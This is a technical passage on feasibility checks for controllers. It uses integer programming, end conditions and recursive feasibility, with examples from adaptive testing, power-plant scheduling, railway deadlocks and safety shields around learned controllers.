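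**At least once in every k steps.** This rule has two possible meanings. Herlihy, Prins and colleagues (2021), in *Planning to Fairly Allocate*, divide time into fixed blocks and require at least one action in each. With blocks of seven days, an inspection on day 1 and another on day 14 satisfy the rule, although 12 days pass between them. If the rule should cover any k consecutive steps, it needs one constraint for each starting step t:

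xₜ + xₜ₊₁ + … + xₜ₊ₖ₋₁ ≥ 1

The first few of these windows include steps in the past. If k is 7 and four days have passed without an inspection, one must happen in the next three days.

Herlihy and colleagues study how to allocate a limited number of health interventions among patients, such as support for people who use a breathing device for sleep apnoea. Their method plans from known probabilities and is not a learned controller. They also allow a different fairness rule, under which each patient must receive the intervention in at least a fraction ψ of the T steps. Each patient's quota is therefore ψT, rounded up.

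Herlihy and colleagues prove that the fixed-block rule and a limit on interventions per step together give a totally unimodular table of constraints, meaning that every square sub-table has a determinant of 0, 1 or −1. If the limits are whole numbers, any relaxation that has a solution also has a whole-number solution, so the solver doesn't need to branch. They nevertheless reject the integer program for their own problem, because the work of computing its objective grows exponentially with the number of steps. A lookahead check avoids this difficulty because its objective is zero. The patients' responses are random, but these constraints depend only on who receives the intervention, so checking them would be exact and quick.

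This property can fail with sliding windows. Suppose a technician can inspect one machine a day. Machine P needs an inspection in every two consecutive days, Q in every three, and R in every six. The relaxation can give P half an inspection each day, Q a third and R a sixth, which adds up to exactly one a day and satisfies every window. But no schedule of whole inspections works for eight days or more. The technician would have to inspect R on some day other than the first or last, and P on the days before and after it, which leaves three consecutive days without an inspection of Q.

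**Minimum on and off times.** A machine may have to stay on for at least k steps after starting and off for at least m steps after stopping. Let uₜ be 1 if it is on in step t, vₜ be 1 if it starts then, and wₜ be 1 if it stops then. The constraints are:

- uₜ − uₜ₋₁ = vₜ − wₜ
- vₜ₋ₖ₊₁ + … + vₜ ≤ uₜ
- wₜ₋ₘ₊₁ + … + wₜ ≤ 1 − uₜ

The second constraint keeps the machine on if it started within the last k steps, and the third keeps it off if it stopped within the last m. Starts and stops before the current step are constants.

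These constraints come from work by Rajan and Takriti on unit commitment, the problem of deciding which power plants to run in each period. According to *Tight Formulations for Unit Commitment with Different Levels of Details* (2026), they proved that the constraints describe the convex hull for a single plant. Every corner of the relaxation's feasible region is therefore a whole-number solution, so one plant's minimum times need no branching by themselves. This remains true after adding limits on the plant's output when it is on. A demand that several plants must meet together can still require branching.

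The start variables tighten the relaxation. Without them, a designer could write a minimum on-time of three steps as uₜ − uₜ₋₁ ≤ uₜ₊₁ and uₜ − uₜ₋₁ ≤ uₜ₊₂. The relaxation then allows the sequence 0, ½, 1, ½, ½, because each rise of ½ is followed by two values of at least ½. With start variables, the two half starts add up to one by the fourth step, so the machine must be fully on at that step.

Exact descriptions can also be much larger than Rajan and Takriti's, whose size grows in proportion to the number of periods. *A Convex Primal Formulation for Convex Hull Pricing* (2016) compares one that lists every feasible on-off plan, and so grows exponentially with the number of periods, with another whose number of variables grows as the cube of the number of periods.

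### Shadow tests

Computerised adaptive testing in education is a mature example of the whole approach. The test software chooses each question from a pool, using the answers so far to estimate the examinee's ability. The complete test must also follow content rules, such as how many questions cover each topic, how many words the questions contain, and which questions can't appear together because one gives away the answer to another.

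Choosing the most informative question each time can make it impossible to meet a test's content requirements. If a ten-question test needs four geometry questions and the first seven are all on algebra, only three places remain, and questions already answered cannot be replaced.

Van der Linden and Reese (1998), in *A model for optimal constrained adaptive testing*, proposed solving an integer program before each question. The program assembles a complete test that contains every question already given and follows all the content rules. This is called a shadow test, because the examinee never sees it as a whole. The examinee next receives the most informative unanswered question in the shadow test, and the other unanswered questions return to the pool. After the examinee answers, the procedure repeats with a new estimate of ability.

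Van der Linden and Veldkamp (2002), in *Constraining Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing with Shadow Tests*, give the model in a general form. Let xᵢ be 1 if question i is in the shadow test, θ the current estimate of ability, and Iᵢ(θ) the information that question i provides at that ability. The program is to maximise Σ Iᵢ(θ)xᵢ subject to:

- For each topic or other category, the number of selected questions lies between a lower and an upper bound
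- For each quantity, such as word count, the total Σ qᵢxᵢ lies between a lower and an upper bound
- The test has n questions: Σ xᵢ = n
- xᵢ = 1 for every question already given
- Every xᵢ is 0 or 1

The selector is a statistical rule, not a neural network, and it takes its next action from the solver's plan. A lookahead check instead tests an action that a separate controller has proposed. To use the same model as a check, a designer would set the proposed question's variable to 1 and the objective to zero. Unlike the jobs left out of slot 1 in the workshop, the other questions must stay free, because xᵢ = 1 means that question i appears somewhere in the test, not that it comes next.

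Van der Linden and Veldkamp explain why the test can always be completed within its constraints. Only the objective changes between questions, and all the questions already given were part of an earlier solution, so the previous shadow test still satisfies every constraint. That shadow test is the witness plan in the induction proof. The examinee's unpredictable answers affect which questions are informative, but not which tests are allowed. A controller whose constraints depend on random events does not have this guarantee.

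Van der Linden and Reese simulated the method with a pool of 753 questions from the Law School Admission Test and 433 constraints. For tests of realistic length, the constraints did not make ability estimation less efficient. Content rules that conflict more strongly with the best choice of questions could reduce efficiency.

An alternative, the weighted-deviations method, looks ahead only to a weighted sum of the final test's attributes, not to the test itself. *Capitalization on item calibration error in computer adaptive testing* describes a comparison on an adaptive version of the same exam, in which this method violated some constraints and estimated ability less accurately than shadow tests did.

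Added constraints can make even this method infeasible. To prevent examinees from sharing popular questions, van der Linden and Veldkamp exclude some overused questions at random for each examinee by setting xᵢ = 0. If no valid test remains, the program drops all these exclusions and solves again. *TestDesign*, an R package by Choi and Lim (2024), also lets users penalise excluded questions heavily in the objective instead of banning them, so that the solver uses one only when necessary.

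### Finding out why no plan exists

Dropping constraints works for shadow tests because their designers know which ones are dispensable. In other cases, someone first has to find out whether the infeasibility comes from the real situation or from an error in the program.

One method adds slack variables to constraints to measure how far a plan breaks them. A limit a·x ≤ b becomes a·x ≤ b + s, with s ≥ 0, and the program minimises the weighted sum of the slacks. If the minimum is zero, a valid plan exists. Otherwise, the positive slacks show one way to relax the limits that makes a plan possible with the smallest weighted total change.

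For the workshop after D alone, the smallest total slack is 1 if all weights are equal. The solver can reach it by leaving one job unfinished or by letting two jobs use the tool in the same slot. These outcomes are very different in practice, and only the weights can distinguish them. If there is no second tool, the tool constraint should have no slack, since even a large weight would not strictly forbid breaking it. The variables must also remain whole numbers, because with pairwise conflicts the relaxed program would set everything to ½ and report a total slack of zero.

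Another method looks for an irreducible infeasible set, a group of constraints that cannot all be satisfied together but could be if any one were removed. In the workshop with one tool constraint per slot, the set contains the three job constraints and the two tool constraints but not the bench limits, so adding a bench would not remove the conflict.

A deletion algorithm finds an irreducible infeasible set by removing constraints one at a time, putting each back only if the rest become feasible without it. Once the algorithm has tested every constraint, those that remain form the set. The method is simple but has to solve a feasibility problem for each constraint.

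Huitzing, Veldkamp and Verschoor (2004), in *Infeasibility in Automated Test Assembly Models*, tested several such methods on two Dutch educational tests. They deliberately added two errors to each program. One set a lower bound above its upper bound, and the other combined a raised lower bound with three constraints on questions that must not appear together.

The deletion algorithm in CPLEX, a commercial solver, worked on the LP relaxation. In both programs it found the swapped bounds but missed the other error, which caused a conflict only when the variables had to be 0 or 1. After the researchers corrected the swapped bounds in the biology test, the relaxation became feasible but the integer program was still infeasible, and the algorithm could not identify the cause. A version that required the variables to be 0 or 1 found both errors. With the computers and software of 2004, it took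 50 seconds on the biology test, which had 417 questions to choose from, and nine and a half minutes on the mathematics test, which had 557 questions and 823 constraints.

When Huitzing and colleagues minimised slack alone in the biology test, the solution violated only two constraints. When they gave equal weight to the original objective of making the test informative, it violated 21, because the solver could choose more informative questions by violating constraints. Someone diagnosing a failed check should therefore minimise slack first and consider performance separately.

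On the mathematics test, minimising slack gave a total violation of 6, while repairing one conflicting set at a time gave only 1. If both totals measured the same thing, the true minimum could not be higher than 1, so the solver may have stopped early or the totals may have counted violations differently.

### Choosing a kind of solver

Integer programming suits rules that involve counts, budgets and shared capacities. For some problems, other methods can check feasibility more easily.

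**Dynamic programming** uses the backward definition to work out in advance whether each state is completable, and stores the answers. It suits problems with few states. The workshop has 32 combinations of tool jobs left, slots left, and whether D is done, so a small table could replace the solver. Rastgoftar used this kind of table for the hypersonic aircraft and trained the controller by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state.

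The number of states depends on which jobs are identical. Forty jobs give over a trillion combinations only if they are all different. If 25 are identical tool jobs and the other 15 are identical to one another, a state only needs to include how many of each kind remain, which gives 26 × 16 = 416 combinations for each number of slots left.

**Satisfiability solving**, or SAT, works with true-or-false variables and logical statements such as "A runs in slot 2 or A runs in slot 3". It suits problems that consist mainly of logical rules, such as which switches may be open together, but it can perform very badly on problems that involve counting.

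The workshop after D alone is a small case of the pigeonhole problem, which is to prove that n + 1 pigeons do not fit into n holes if each needs its own. Here the pigeons are three tool jobs and the holes are two slots. Standard SAT solvers are based on resolution, a method of combining two logical statements into a new one. *Generalizing Boolean Satisfiability I* (2011) reports a 1985 proof by Haken that, when the rules are written as pairwise conflicts, the length of even the shortest resolution proof grows faster than any polynomial in n. *On Tackling the Limits of Resolution in SAT Solving* (2017) describes the growth as exponential.

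A SAT solver can easily handle three jobs and two slots, but it could struggle with 20 tool jobs and 19 slots. An integer program with one tool constraint per slot can show that the jobs don't fit by adding up the constraints, since 19 slots provide 19 uses of the tool and the jobs need 20. *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics* likewise notes that cutting planes give simple proofs for pigeonhole problems that are hard for resolution. A SAT model can avoid the difficulty by using extra variables to encode the count, but the designer has to recognise that a count is involved.

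**Constraint programming** lets a variable take any value from a list and provides ready-made constraints for common situations. In the workshop, each tool job would have one variable for its slot, and an "all different" constraint would require the three jobs to have different slots. With only slots 2 and 3 available, a solver that compares the number of jobs with the number of slots immediately finds that the constraint can't be met.

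Constraint programming is particularly useful for jobs with long and varied durations. An eight-hour day divided into minutes needs 480 start variables for each job in the integer programs above, but only one in constraint programming. Integer programming tends to be better when many jobs draw on the same budget, because its relaxation includes all the constraints at once, while constraint programming mostly processes them one at a time.

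Problems often combine these features, so several solvers are worth trying on states that the controller actually reaches. Switching between integer programming solvers is easy because the model is separate from the algorithm that solves it. For example, Choi and Lim's package can pass the same shadow-test model to any of five solvers.

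## Choosing how far ahead to look

A shadow test always covers the whole examination, because the examination has a fixed length and the pool already contains every question. A lookahead check can likewise model the whole remaining episode if the episode has a definite end, the data for its later steps are available, and the solver can finish before the next decision is due. The workshop's day meets these conditions, as does a delivery route whose customers have all placed their orders. The check then needs no end constraints beyond the episode's own, and the induction proof for full episodes applies.

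Many controllers work on tasks that never end. Trains run day after day, and a factory receives new orders while it works on old ones. Even a task that does end may have too many steps to model, since each step adds variables and tends to lengthen the solve. In either case, the designer has to limit the program to a horizon of N steps and decide what must be true of the last modelled state.

### A horizon that stops too early

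Suppose the workshop's check models only slot 2 after the proposed action in slot 1. It can no longer require each job to run exactly once, because some jobs may run in slot 3, outside the program. The requirement becomes "at most once". After D alone, the program is:

- One tool: A2 + B2 + C2 ≤ 1
- Two benches: A2 + B2 + C2 ≤ 2
- All three variables are 0 or 1

Setting A2 = 1 or leaving both benches empty solves the integer program. The check therefore accepts D alone, which leads to a dead end.

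The program lacks an end condition, a requirement on the state after slot 2. By the counting rule, the rest of the day can be completed if the number of unfinished jobs among A, B and C is at most the number of slots left, and if D is done or at least one slot is left. One slot is left after slot 2, and D has already run, so the end condition becomes

(1 − A2) + (1 − B2) + (1 − C2) ≤ 1, or A2 + B2 + C2 ≥ 2.

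The tool constraint limits the same sum to 1. The program is now infeasible, so the check rejects running D alone. If the controller proposes A and D instead, only B and C remain. Running B in slot 2 leaves one tool job, C, for the one remaining slot, so the check accepts the proposal.

To prevent false acceptances, an end condition must guarantee that the remaining jobs can be completed. It is not enough for every completable state to satisfy the condition. For example, every completable state has at least as many bench places left as unfinished jobs. Suppose a designer uses this as the end condition. After D in slot 1 and A in slot 2, B and C remain and slot 3 has two bench places, so the condition holds and the check accepts the dead end again.

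The workshop's counting rule is exact, so it could reject D alone without modelling slot 2. Lookahead helps when the designer knows only a stricter end condition, because the modelled steps give the controller time to reach a state that meets it.

### Recursive feasibility

A fixed-length horizon moves forward with the controller, so each new program includes a step that the previous one left out, and that step could make the program infeasible. A check is recursively feasible if the next program always has a solution after the controller carries out an action that passed. At least one action will then pass at every later step.

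The end condition has to support this. Let E be the set of states that satisfy it. Every state in E must have an immediately valid action that leads to another state in E, a property called invariance. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, give the short proof that is standard in predictive control, a method that plans a fixed number of steps, carries out the first action and plans again:

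1. At step t, the solver finds a plan aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊ₙ₋₁ of n actions, whose last state is in E.
2. The controller carries out aₜ. If the model is correct, the other n − 1 actions remain valid and still lead to the same state in E.
3. That state has a safe action e, which leads to another state in E.
4. The plan aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊ₙ₋₁, e therefore has n actions, meets every constraint and ends in E. It solves the program at step t + 1.

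In the full-episode proof, the rest of the old plan was enough because the end of the episode was fixed. Here the plan has to grow by one action at each step. In the workshop, the safe action is to run one unfinished tool job, if any remain, together with D if D is not done. This uses up one slot and one tool job, so the end condition still holds.

As before, the controller may choose any action that passes, because the check has found a feasible plan that starts with it.

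### Feasible now and feasible for ever

*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of feasible state. A state is initially feasible if the program has a solution there. It is endlessly feasible if the program also has a solution in every later state, however the controller chooses among the actions that pass the check. Theories of predictive control often require only that some choice keeps the program feasible. A shield around a learned controller needs endless feasibility, because the controller may take any action that passes.

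Their main example is a car approaching a stationary obstacle. The car can brake at up to 10 m/s², and the model advances in steps of 0.1 seconds. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the obstacle is 15 metres away. Under full braking, the car covers 2.0 metres in the first step, 1.9 in the second and 1.8 in the third, reaching 14.4 metres after nine steps and 15.5 after ten. A nine-step check finds a valid plan, but the car needs 21 metres to stop, so a collision is already unavoidable. The state is initially feasible for that check but not endlessly feasible.

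In simulations with a predictive controller and no end condition, Yang and colleagues found that short horizons caused crashes from states where a more cautious controller could have stopped. Lengthening the horizon reduced the problem. With these brakes, the car can slow by 1 m/s per step, so a 20-step check covers a complete stop from any speed up to 20 m/s and needs no end condition. Other systems have no such safe length because a mistake may take arbitrarily long to cause a violation.

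For the car, a formula can replace the long horizon. Under constant braking, the stopping distance from speed v is v²/20 metres, and Yang and colleagues require the distance to the obstacle to be at least this much in the current and next states. The formula slightly underestimates the stopping distance in their stepwise model. If a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 20 metres from the obstacle, one step of full braking leaves it 18 metres away at 19 m/s, but the formula then requires 18.05 metres. At whole-number speeds, a car in the model needs v(v + 1)/20 metres to stop. A designer who derives an end condition in continuous time should therefore check that it is invariant in the program's time steps.

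Yang and colleagues also tested conditions that were too strict, including one that required a distance of at least 0.5v² metres, which is 200 metres at 20 m/s. A condition that is too weak or too strict reduces the number of endlessly feasible states. A weak condition lets the controller brake too late, while a strict one makes the program infeasible in many states from which the car could easily stop.

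### The predictive safety filter

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, place a program of this kind between a learned controller and a physical system. They call it a predictive safety filter. In its basic form, it assumes that the model is exact within a known region. When the controller proposes the action u_L in state x, the filter minimises ‖u_L − u₀‖, the distance between the proposed action and the one it will apply, subject to these constraints:

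- The plan starts at the current state: x₀ = x
- Each state follows from the one before: xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ)
- Every state and action stays within its limits
- Every state and action stays in the region where the model is exact
- The last state, x_N, lies in the end set S

If u_L is the start of a valid plan, the minimum is zero and the filter applies u_L unchanged. Otherwise, it applies u₀, the nearest action that starts a valid plan. A designer can turn this into a yes-or-no check by fixing u₀ = u_L and dropping the objective.

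The 2018 filter requires less of its end set than the proof of recursive feasibility does. S needs a backup controller that keeps the system within its limits for ever once it has entered S, but the system may leave S along the way. There may then be no safe action to append, so the N-step program can become infeasible even though it had a solution one step earlier. The filter handles this as follows:

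1. It tries to solve the program for N steps. If it succeeds, it applies the first action and records the time.
2. If it fails, it shortens the horizon by the number of steps since the last success and solves again. The unused part of the last successful plan has exactly this length, so a solution exists.
3. When the horizon has shrunk to zero, the system is in S and the backup controller takes over.

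Suppose N is 20 and the last success was at step 100. If the full program keeps failing, the filter plans 19 steps ahead at step 101, 18 at step 102, and so on down to one at step 119. At step 120 the backup controller acts. At each of these steps the filter still tries the 20-step program first, so the learned controller can regain control. Solving the shorter program keeps the applied action as close as possible to the one the learned controller proposed. A simpler design would replay the stored plan, which needs no further solving but ignores the learned controller for a while.

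Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that a learned policy had to swing from hanging down to upright. The angle had to stay between −60 and 185 degrees, with upright at 180, so the pendulum could overshoot by only 5 degrees. The end set contained states within 30 degrees of hanging down with a speed of at most 30 degrees per second, and the backup controller applied no force. With a horizon of 20 steps, the pendulum was upright after eight episodes and had broken no limit. The same learned policy broke the limits without the filter. The test covered only this task and used an extended filter that allows for errors in a model learned from data.

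The upright position is far outside the end set. The plan behind each accepted action ended near the bottom, but the pendulum did not have to follow it there. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) explain more generally that the filter can operate in every state from which the system can reach the end set within N steps, so even a small end set can let it protect a much larger region.

The filter usually deals with continuous quantities such as angles and forces. Both the step of appending a safe action and the fallback on the old plan also work with integer variables, because neither relies on continuity. Other parts of the design change:

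- **Distance between actions.** Running job B instead of A is not a slightly different action in the way that a slightly smaller force is. The designer has to count or weight the changed decisions, or use a yes-or-no check.
- **The solver.** Wabersich and Zeilinger used IPOPT, which searches for solutions of smooth problems from a starting point and may miss one that exists. Branch and bound can prove that an integer linear program has no solution, but the proof may take a long time.
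- **The end set.** For linear systems with linear constraints, systematic procedures can compute one. Vujanic and Hill (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Dynamic Traffic Optimization Of Railway Systems*, note that no general result of this kind exists for systems with logical decisions, so designers usually have to derive an end set for each application.

### Trains that block one another

An example railway line connects a west yard and an east yard, each with room for any number of trains. The line has a single track except at one station, which has two. Four signals stand between the station and the east yard, and one train can wait at each. Train 1 is in the station and train 2 is in the west yard, both going east. Train 3 is going west and is waiting at the signal nearest the east yard.

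The station has a free track, so a controller may send train 2 there. But then trains 1 and 2 occupy the only place where train 3 could pass them. If either leaves the station, it meets train 3 on the single track. Train 3 can still advance past three signals, but the trains are in a deadlock, meaning they can never all reach their destinations without reversing. If train 3 takes the free station track instead, train 1 can leave for the east, train 3 can continue west and train 2 can follow train 1.

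A longer horizon does not help if the program only forbids collisions. Standing still is always valid, so the solver can find a plan of any length in which no train moves. The check needs an end condition that guarantees the trains can still get past one another.

Vujanic and Hill derive a condition on how far ahead to look for a freight railway. Their planner uses mixed-integer programming and has no learned controller, but a check on a learned dispatcher could use the same condition. They first show the danger of looking too few stops ahead, using three trains, two of which join a single line from separate branches while the third comes the other way. When the program covers only the next two or three stopping places for each train, it accepts a schedule that leaves the trains deadlocked by the next planning step, even though all travel times are exactly as predicted.

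In their model, each stopping place has a number of slots, one for each train that can stand there. They call a state safe if every train is at a stopping place and every stopping place has at least one free slot. In an integer program, the number of trains whose plans end at a place must then be at most its number of slots minus one. A place with a single slot must therefore be empty at the end of the plan, though trains may pass through it earlier.

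From a safe state, the trains can always reach another safe state further along their routes by moving one at a time. In a safe state, every place has a free slot, so any train can run to its next stop. If it fills that place, a train that was already waiting there moves next. Every other place still has a free slot, so this train can also run to its next stop, and the procedure continues until all the trains have moved. It is slow, but it has the same role as the safe action in the proof of recursive feasibility.

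The planner gives each train its own horizon. It starts with the next stopping place on each route and extends the horizon where necessary until the end state is safe. If the program has no solution, the planner extends a horizon further and tries again. An infeasible program with short horizons does not prove a deadlock, because the trains may need more distance to resolve their conflicts. If the program remains infeasible when it includes every train's entire route, the trains are deadlocked.

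Vujanic and Hill prove that a feasible program with safe horizons is also recursively feasible. The proof holds for any feasible schedule, so the solver can stop at the first one it finds. It assumes known travel times, fixed routes and unlimited room at the final destinations. Each new horizon must also end at least as far along the route as the previous one. In one example, a train sets off under a plan that ends at the eighth place, and the next plan ends at the fifth. Both end states are safe, but the second program has no solution because the trains have already started moving in an order that suited the first plan.

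### How hard it is to recognise a deadlock in advance

Railway deadlocks are sometimes easy to predict. *Avoiding Deadlocks via Weak Deadlock Sets* (Oriolo and Russo Russo, 2024) studies a general network in which each item follows a given route and each place has a limited number of slots. A group of full places is at a standstill if every item in it needs to move to another place in the group. When every place has at least two slots, earlier research shows that the items can reach their destinations if and only if no such standstill already exists. A computer can test this in polynomial time, so a one-step check is enough.

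Places with one slot make the problem harder. In the example above, a standstill is already unavoidable when train 2 enters the station, although it has not happened yet. Deciding whether a state will end in deadlock is NP-hard even on simple grids where every place has one slot. On networks without loops, it is easy if every place has one slot but NP-hard if places have different numbers of slots, up to three. Single-slot places are common on railways. Oriolo and Russo Russo report that only about 11% of the United States network had double track in 2015.

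They propose a rule that is quick to check. A state is "wise" if no item occupies a single-slot place. A wise state is completable if it also contains no "weak deadlock set", a broader version of the standstill pattern that can include some single-slot places, although wrong moves can still lead from it to a deadlock. On networks without loops, a wise state is completable exactly when it contains no such set. The rule also permits some states with full two-track stations that Vujanic and Hill's rule forbids. The model assumes that each train fits into one slot, but real freight trains can be longer.

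### Extending the horizon until the answer is certain

A check that includes the trains' entire routes needs no end condition, but its horizon may have to be very long. Luteberget (2021), in *Improving Online Railway Deadlock Detection using a Partial Order Reduction*, reduces the number of steps with a SAT solver. The method leaves out travel times, because they don't affect whether the trains can eventually pass. It adds one planning step at a time until it finds a complete plan or proves that none exists.

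Finding a plan usually takes few steps, since many trains can move in the same step. Proving a deadlock takes more, because the trains might still be making small movements towards one. Luteberget compared three ways of deciding when to stop. The simplest continues up to a bound calculated from the route lengths. The second requires at least one train to advance in every step, and reports a deadlock when none can. The third also requires every train to make each move as early as possible, so the solver need not consider the same movements at different times.

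In one test, two trains approached each other along a line of stations whose tracks were all too short for them to pass:

| Stations | Calculated bound | Progress in every step | Earliest possible moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22 steps, 0.15 s | 13 steps, 0.19 s | 3 steps, 0.00 s |
| 8 | 46 steps, 18.90 s | 25 steps, 6.70 s | 3 steps, 0.00 s |
| 10 | over 60 s | 31 steps, 35.90 s | 3 steps, 0.00 s |
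| 100 | over 60 s | over 60 s | 3 steps, 0.28 s |

Luteberget also used 20 benchmark cases with two to seven trains, and 12 of the cases were bound for deadlock. The version with the earliest possible moves solved each case in at most eight steps and 0.19 seconds, well within the 10 seconds to one minute that Luteberget considers acceptable for live use. An earlier integer-programming method had taken more than 60 seconds on seven cases, all bound for deadlock.

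Luteberget took the integer-programming times in that comparison from the earlier publication, which used different hardware and also calculated where to park trains for recovery, so the comparison does not establish that SAT solvers are better for this problem. Even the simplest SAT version solved all 20 cases in at most 3.3 seconds, so shortening the horizon explains only part of the difference. The table is better evidence of the horizon's effect, since the solver and computer were the same throughout. These tests involved no learned controller either, but Luteberget suggests using the method to check the plans of heuristic dispatching systems.

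### Where an end condition comes from

The simplest end condition is a parking state, in which the system can remain indefinitely without breaking a rule. A stationary car is one example, and a pendulum hanging at rest is another. It is easy to verify, but the check blocks every action from which the controller cannot reach the parking state within the horizon. In the workshop, the parking state is a finished day's work. The effect on the eight immediately valid choices in slot 1 depends on how far the check looks:

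| Slots modelled after slot 1 | End condition | Choices accepted | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | Counting rule | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | All jobs finished | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 and 3 | All jobs finished | 6 | 0 | 0 |

If the integer program models only slot 2, requiring all jobs to be finished is safe but useless, because the controller can do nothing in slot 1. Modelling one more slot removes every false rejection.

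A conservative rule allows more end states than a single parking state does. Under Vujanic and Hill's rule, for example, trains can wait at any station as long as one slot stays free. Such a rule takes some insight to find and prove, but it is then easy to use, and the controller can break it between checks as long as a plan exists to satisfy it again. The rule can still make schedules worse. In one set of tests, Vujanic and Hill planned 30 or 60 minutes at a time and built each new plan on the one before. Schedules improved drastically when the solver could revise the last 15 minutes of the previous plan, probably because the trains no longer had to pass through a safe state between plans.

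A designer can also compute an invariant set by repeatedly removing states that have no way to continue, as Rastgoftar did for the hypersonic aircraft. If the model is exact and has a finite number of states, the result is the largest invariant set, and using it as an end condition blocks no more than necessary. But according to the 2021 paper by Wabersich and Zeilinger, such computations are either limited to about three or four state dimensions or rely on approximations that make the set too small.

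Rastgoftar divided the aircraft's four-dimensional state space into about 10,000 cells before removing any. In each cell that remained, between 1 and 20 of the controller's 20 actions were allowed, with fewer near the limits of safe flight. Some of the blocked actions would have led to dead ends, but others may have been harmless. The calculation tests one state per cell and applies the result to the whole cell, so coarse cells can cause it to block harmless actions or allow ones that lead to dead ends. With ten divisions per dimension, an eight-dimensional system would need 100 million cells.

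## Connecting the check to the controller

The integer program, its horizon and its end condition determine which actions pass the check. The designer must also decide which actions to test, and what the controller does when an action fails or the solver returns no answer. If the check is exact and the episode starts in a completable state, all four designs below satisfy every constraint, but they can lead to different actions.

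### Four designs

Suppose the workshop's controller scores each immediately valid choice for slot 1, and the scores add up to 1. The last column shows each completable choice's score divided by the total for the completable choices, 0.30.

| Choice in slot 1 | Score | Completable | Score after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.50 | no | 0 |
| Nothing | 0.20 | no | 0 |
| A | 0.12 | yes | 0.40 |
| C and D | 0.08 | yes | 0.27 |
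| A and D | 0.04 | yes | 0.13 |
| B and D | 0.03 | yes | 0.10 |
| B | 0.02 | yes | 0.07 |
| C | 0.01 | yes | 0.03 |

Before the day begins, the solver finds a witness plan and the shield stores it. The plan is to run A and D, then B, then C.

**Single test**

1. Solve the program with the controller's proposal fixed.
2. If the proposal passes, carry it out.
3. Otherwise, carry out the next action in the stored plan.

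This design works with any controller because it needs only the proposed action. In the workshop, D fails the check, so the shield runs A and D, which the controller scored at only 0.04. The stored plan only has to be feasible, so its actions are safe but not necessarily good.

**Ranked tests**

1. Sort the actions by score.
2. Test them from the top and carry out the first one that passes.
3. If time runs out before one passes, follow the stored plan.

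The controller has to rank its actions. In the workshop, D and "nothing" fail, and the controller runs A alone.

**Mask**

1. Test every immediately valid action.
2. Set the scores of those that fail to zero, and divide the remaining scores by their total.
3. Let the controller choose using the new scores.

This requires a score for every action. A controller that always takes the highest score again runs A, while one that draws at random runs A with probability 0.40. Drawing from the original scores and redrawing after each failed check gives the same probabilities, often with fewer solves. A full mask is therefore most useful when the training method needs all the probabilities, as some do.

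**Nearest action**

1. Leave the variables for the current step free, and add an objective that measures the distance from the proposal.
2. Solve the program once and carry out the first action of the solution.

The controller supplies one proposal. If the distance is the number of jobs changed from that proposal, then when the controller proposes D alone, the program minimises A1 + B1 + C1 + (1 − D1). The minimum is 1, which the solver reaches by adding any one tool job to D. If the scores break the tie, the controller runs C and D. If a controller scores each job separately, the program can instead maximise the total score of the jobs that run.

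*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) calls masks "action masking", the nearest-action design "action projection", and the other two designs "action replacement". It cites an earlier benchmark in which replacement performed best, but that result may not carry over to scheduling, where the quality of a replacement depends heavily on how the shield chooses it.

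### What to do with each solver answer

The shield needs a rule for every answer the solver can give:

- **Feasible:** Carry out the action and store the rest of the witness plan, replacing the old one.
- **Infeasible:** The action leads to a dead end. Try another, or follow the stored plan if the design doesn't allow another attempt.
- **Time limit or error:** Treat the action as not passed and follow the stored plan.

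Following the stored plan doesn't require solving the integer program again. The shield removes each action from the plan once it has been taken and keeps the rest. With a moving horizon, it also adds a safe action at the end, as in the proof of recursive feasibility. If the model is correct, the controller always has a completable action, even if the solver never returns another solution.

For example, after A and D run in slot 1, the stored plan is to run B and then C. If the controller proposes C for slot 2 and the solver reaches its time limit, the shield runs B. Running C would also have worked, so this is a false rejection, but the day's work still gets done.

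The nearest-action design can make better use of a solver run that reaches its time limit. Any whole-number solution found by then satisfies every constraint, so the shield can use it even if a nearer action might exist.

The log should record timeouts and infeasible answers separately. Frequent timeouts mean that the program is too slow. The next action in the stored plan should always pass, so if the solver returns an infeasible answer for it, either the real state differs from the predicted one or the program contains an error. The shield should compare the two states before it follows the plan. Solvers can also return wrong answers, which requires a separate test.

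A fallback should also make progress. Jin and colleagues tested an agent in a small grid world after placing new obstacles across the route it had learned. A shield that replaced each unsafe move with "stop" prevented collisions, but the agent never reached its goal. In another test, a gate stayed closed until the third step, and the same shield did well because waiting at the gate was the best choice. A witness plan avoids the first problem if its end constraint requires it to reach the goal.

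### Starting in a dead end

The shield has no stored plan until the solver finds one, so before the episode begins, it should solve the program with no action fixed. If the program is infeasible, the starting state is a dead end and all four designs will reject every action. Jin and colleagues likewise guarantee safety only if the agent starts in a state that their safety controller covers.

Someone then has to change the problem, for example by postponing the workshop's fourth tool job. The check runs on the shorter list of jobs, and its guarantee covers only that list.

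If the first solve reaches its time limit, the planner does not know whether the day's work can be finished. The workshop can wait for a longer solve, or the planner can propose a schedule, which is quick to check against the constraints.

An unexpected event, such as a broken tool, can also create a dead end during an episode. A workshop can stop until someone decides what to postpone, but a moving vehicle often can't, so its designer has to decide in advance which constraints the controller may break first and by how much.

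### Making sure that some action is always allowed

Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prevent this situation in another way. Their controller is a neural network that steers a simulated robot to a target in an unknown environment, using distance readings from a laser scanner. At each step:

1. If the proposed action meets the requirements, the robot carries it out.
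2. If not, an optimiser searches for the allowed action whose turning speed is closest to the proposed one, under a time limit.
3. If the optimiser fails to find one in time, a solver returns any allowed action.

The requirements rule out collisions in the next movement. They also stop the robot from repeating a recent action in the same place, because the collision rule alone can make it move back and forth. Both requirements apply only to the next action. Before the robot runs, a realizability test therefore checks whether every possible combination of sensor readings and remembered actions leaves at least one allowed action. If it does, these requirements can't produce a dead end, and a one-step check is enough.

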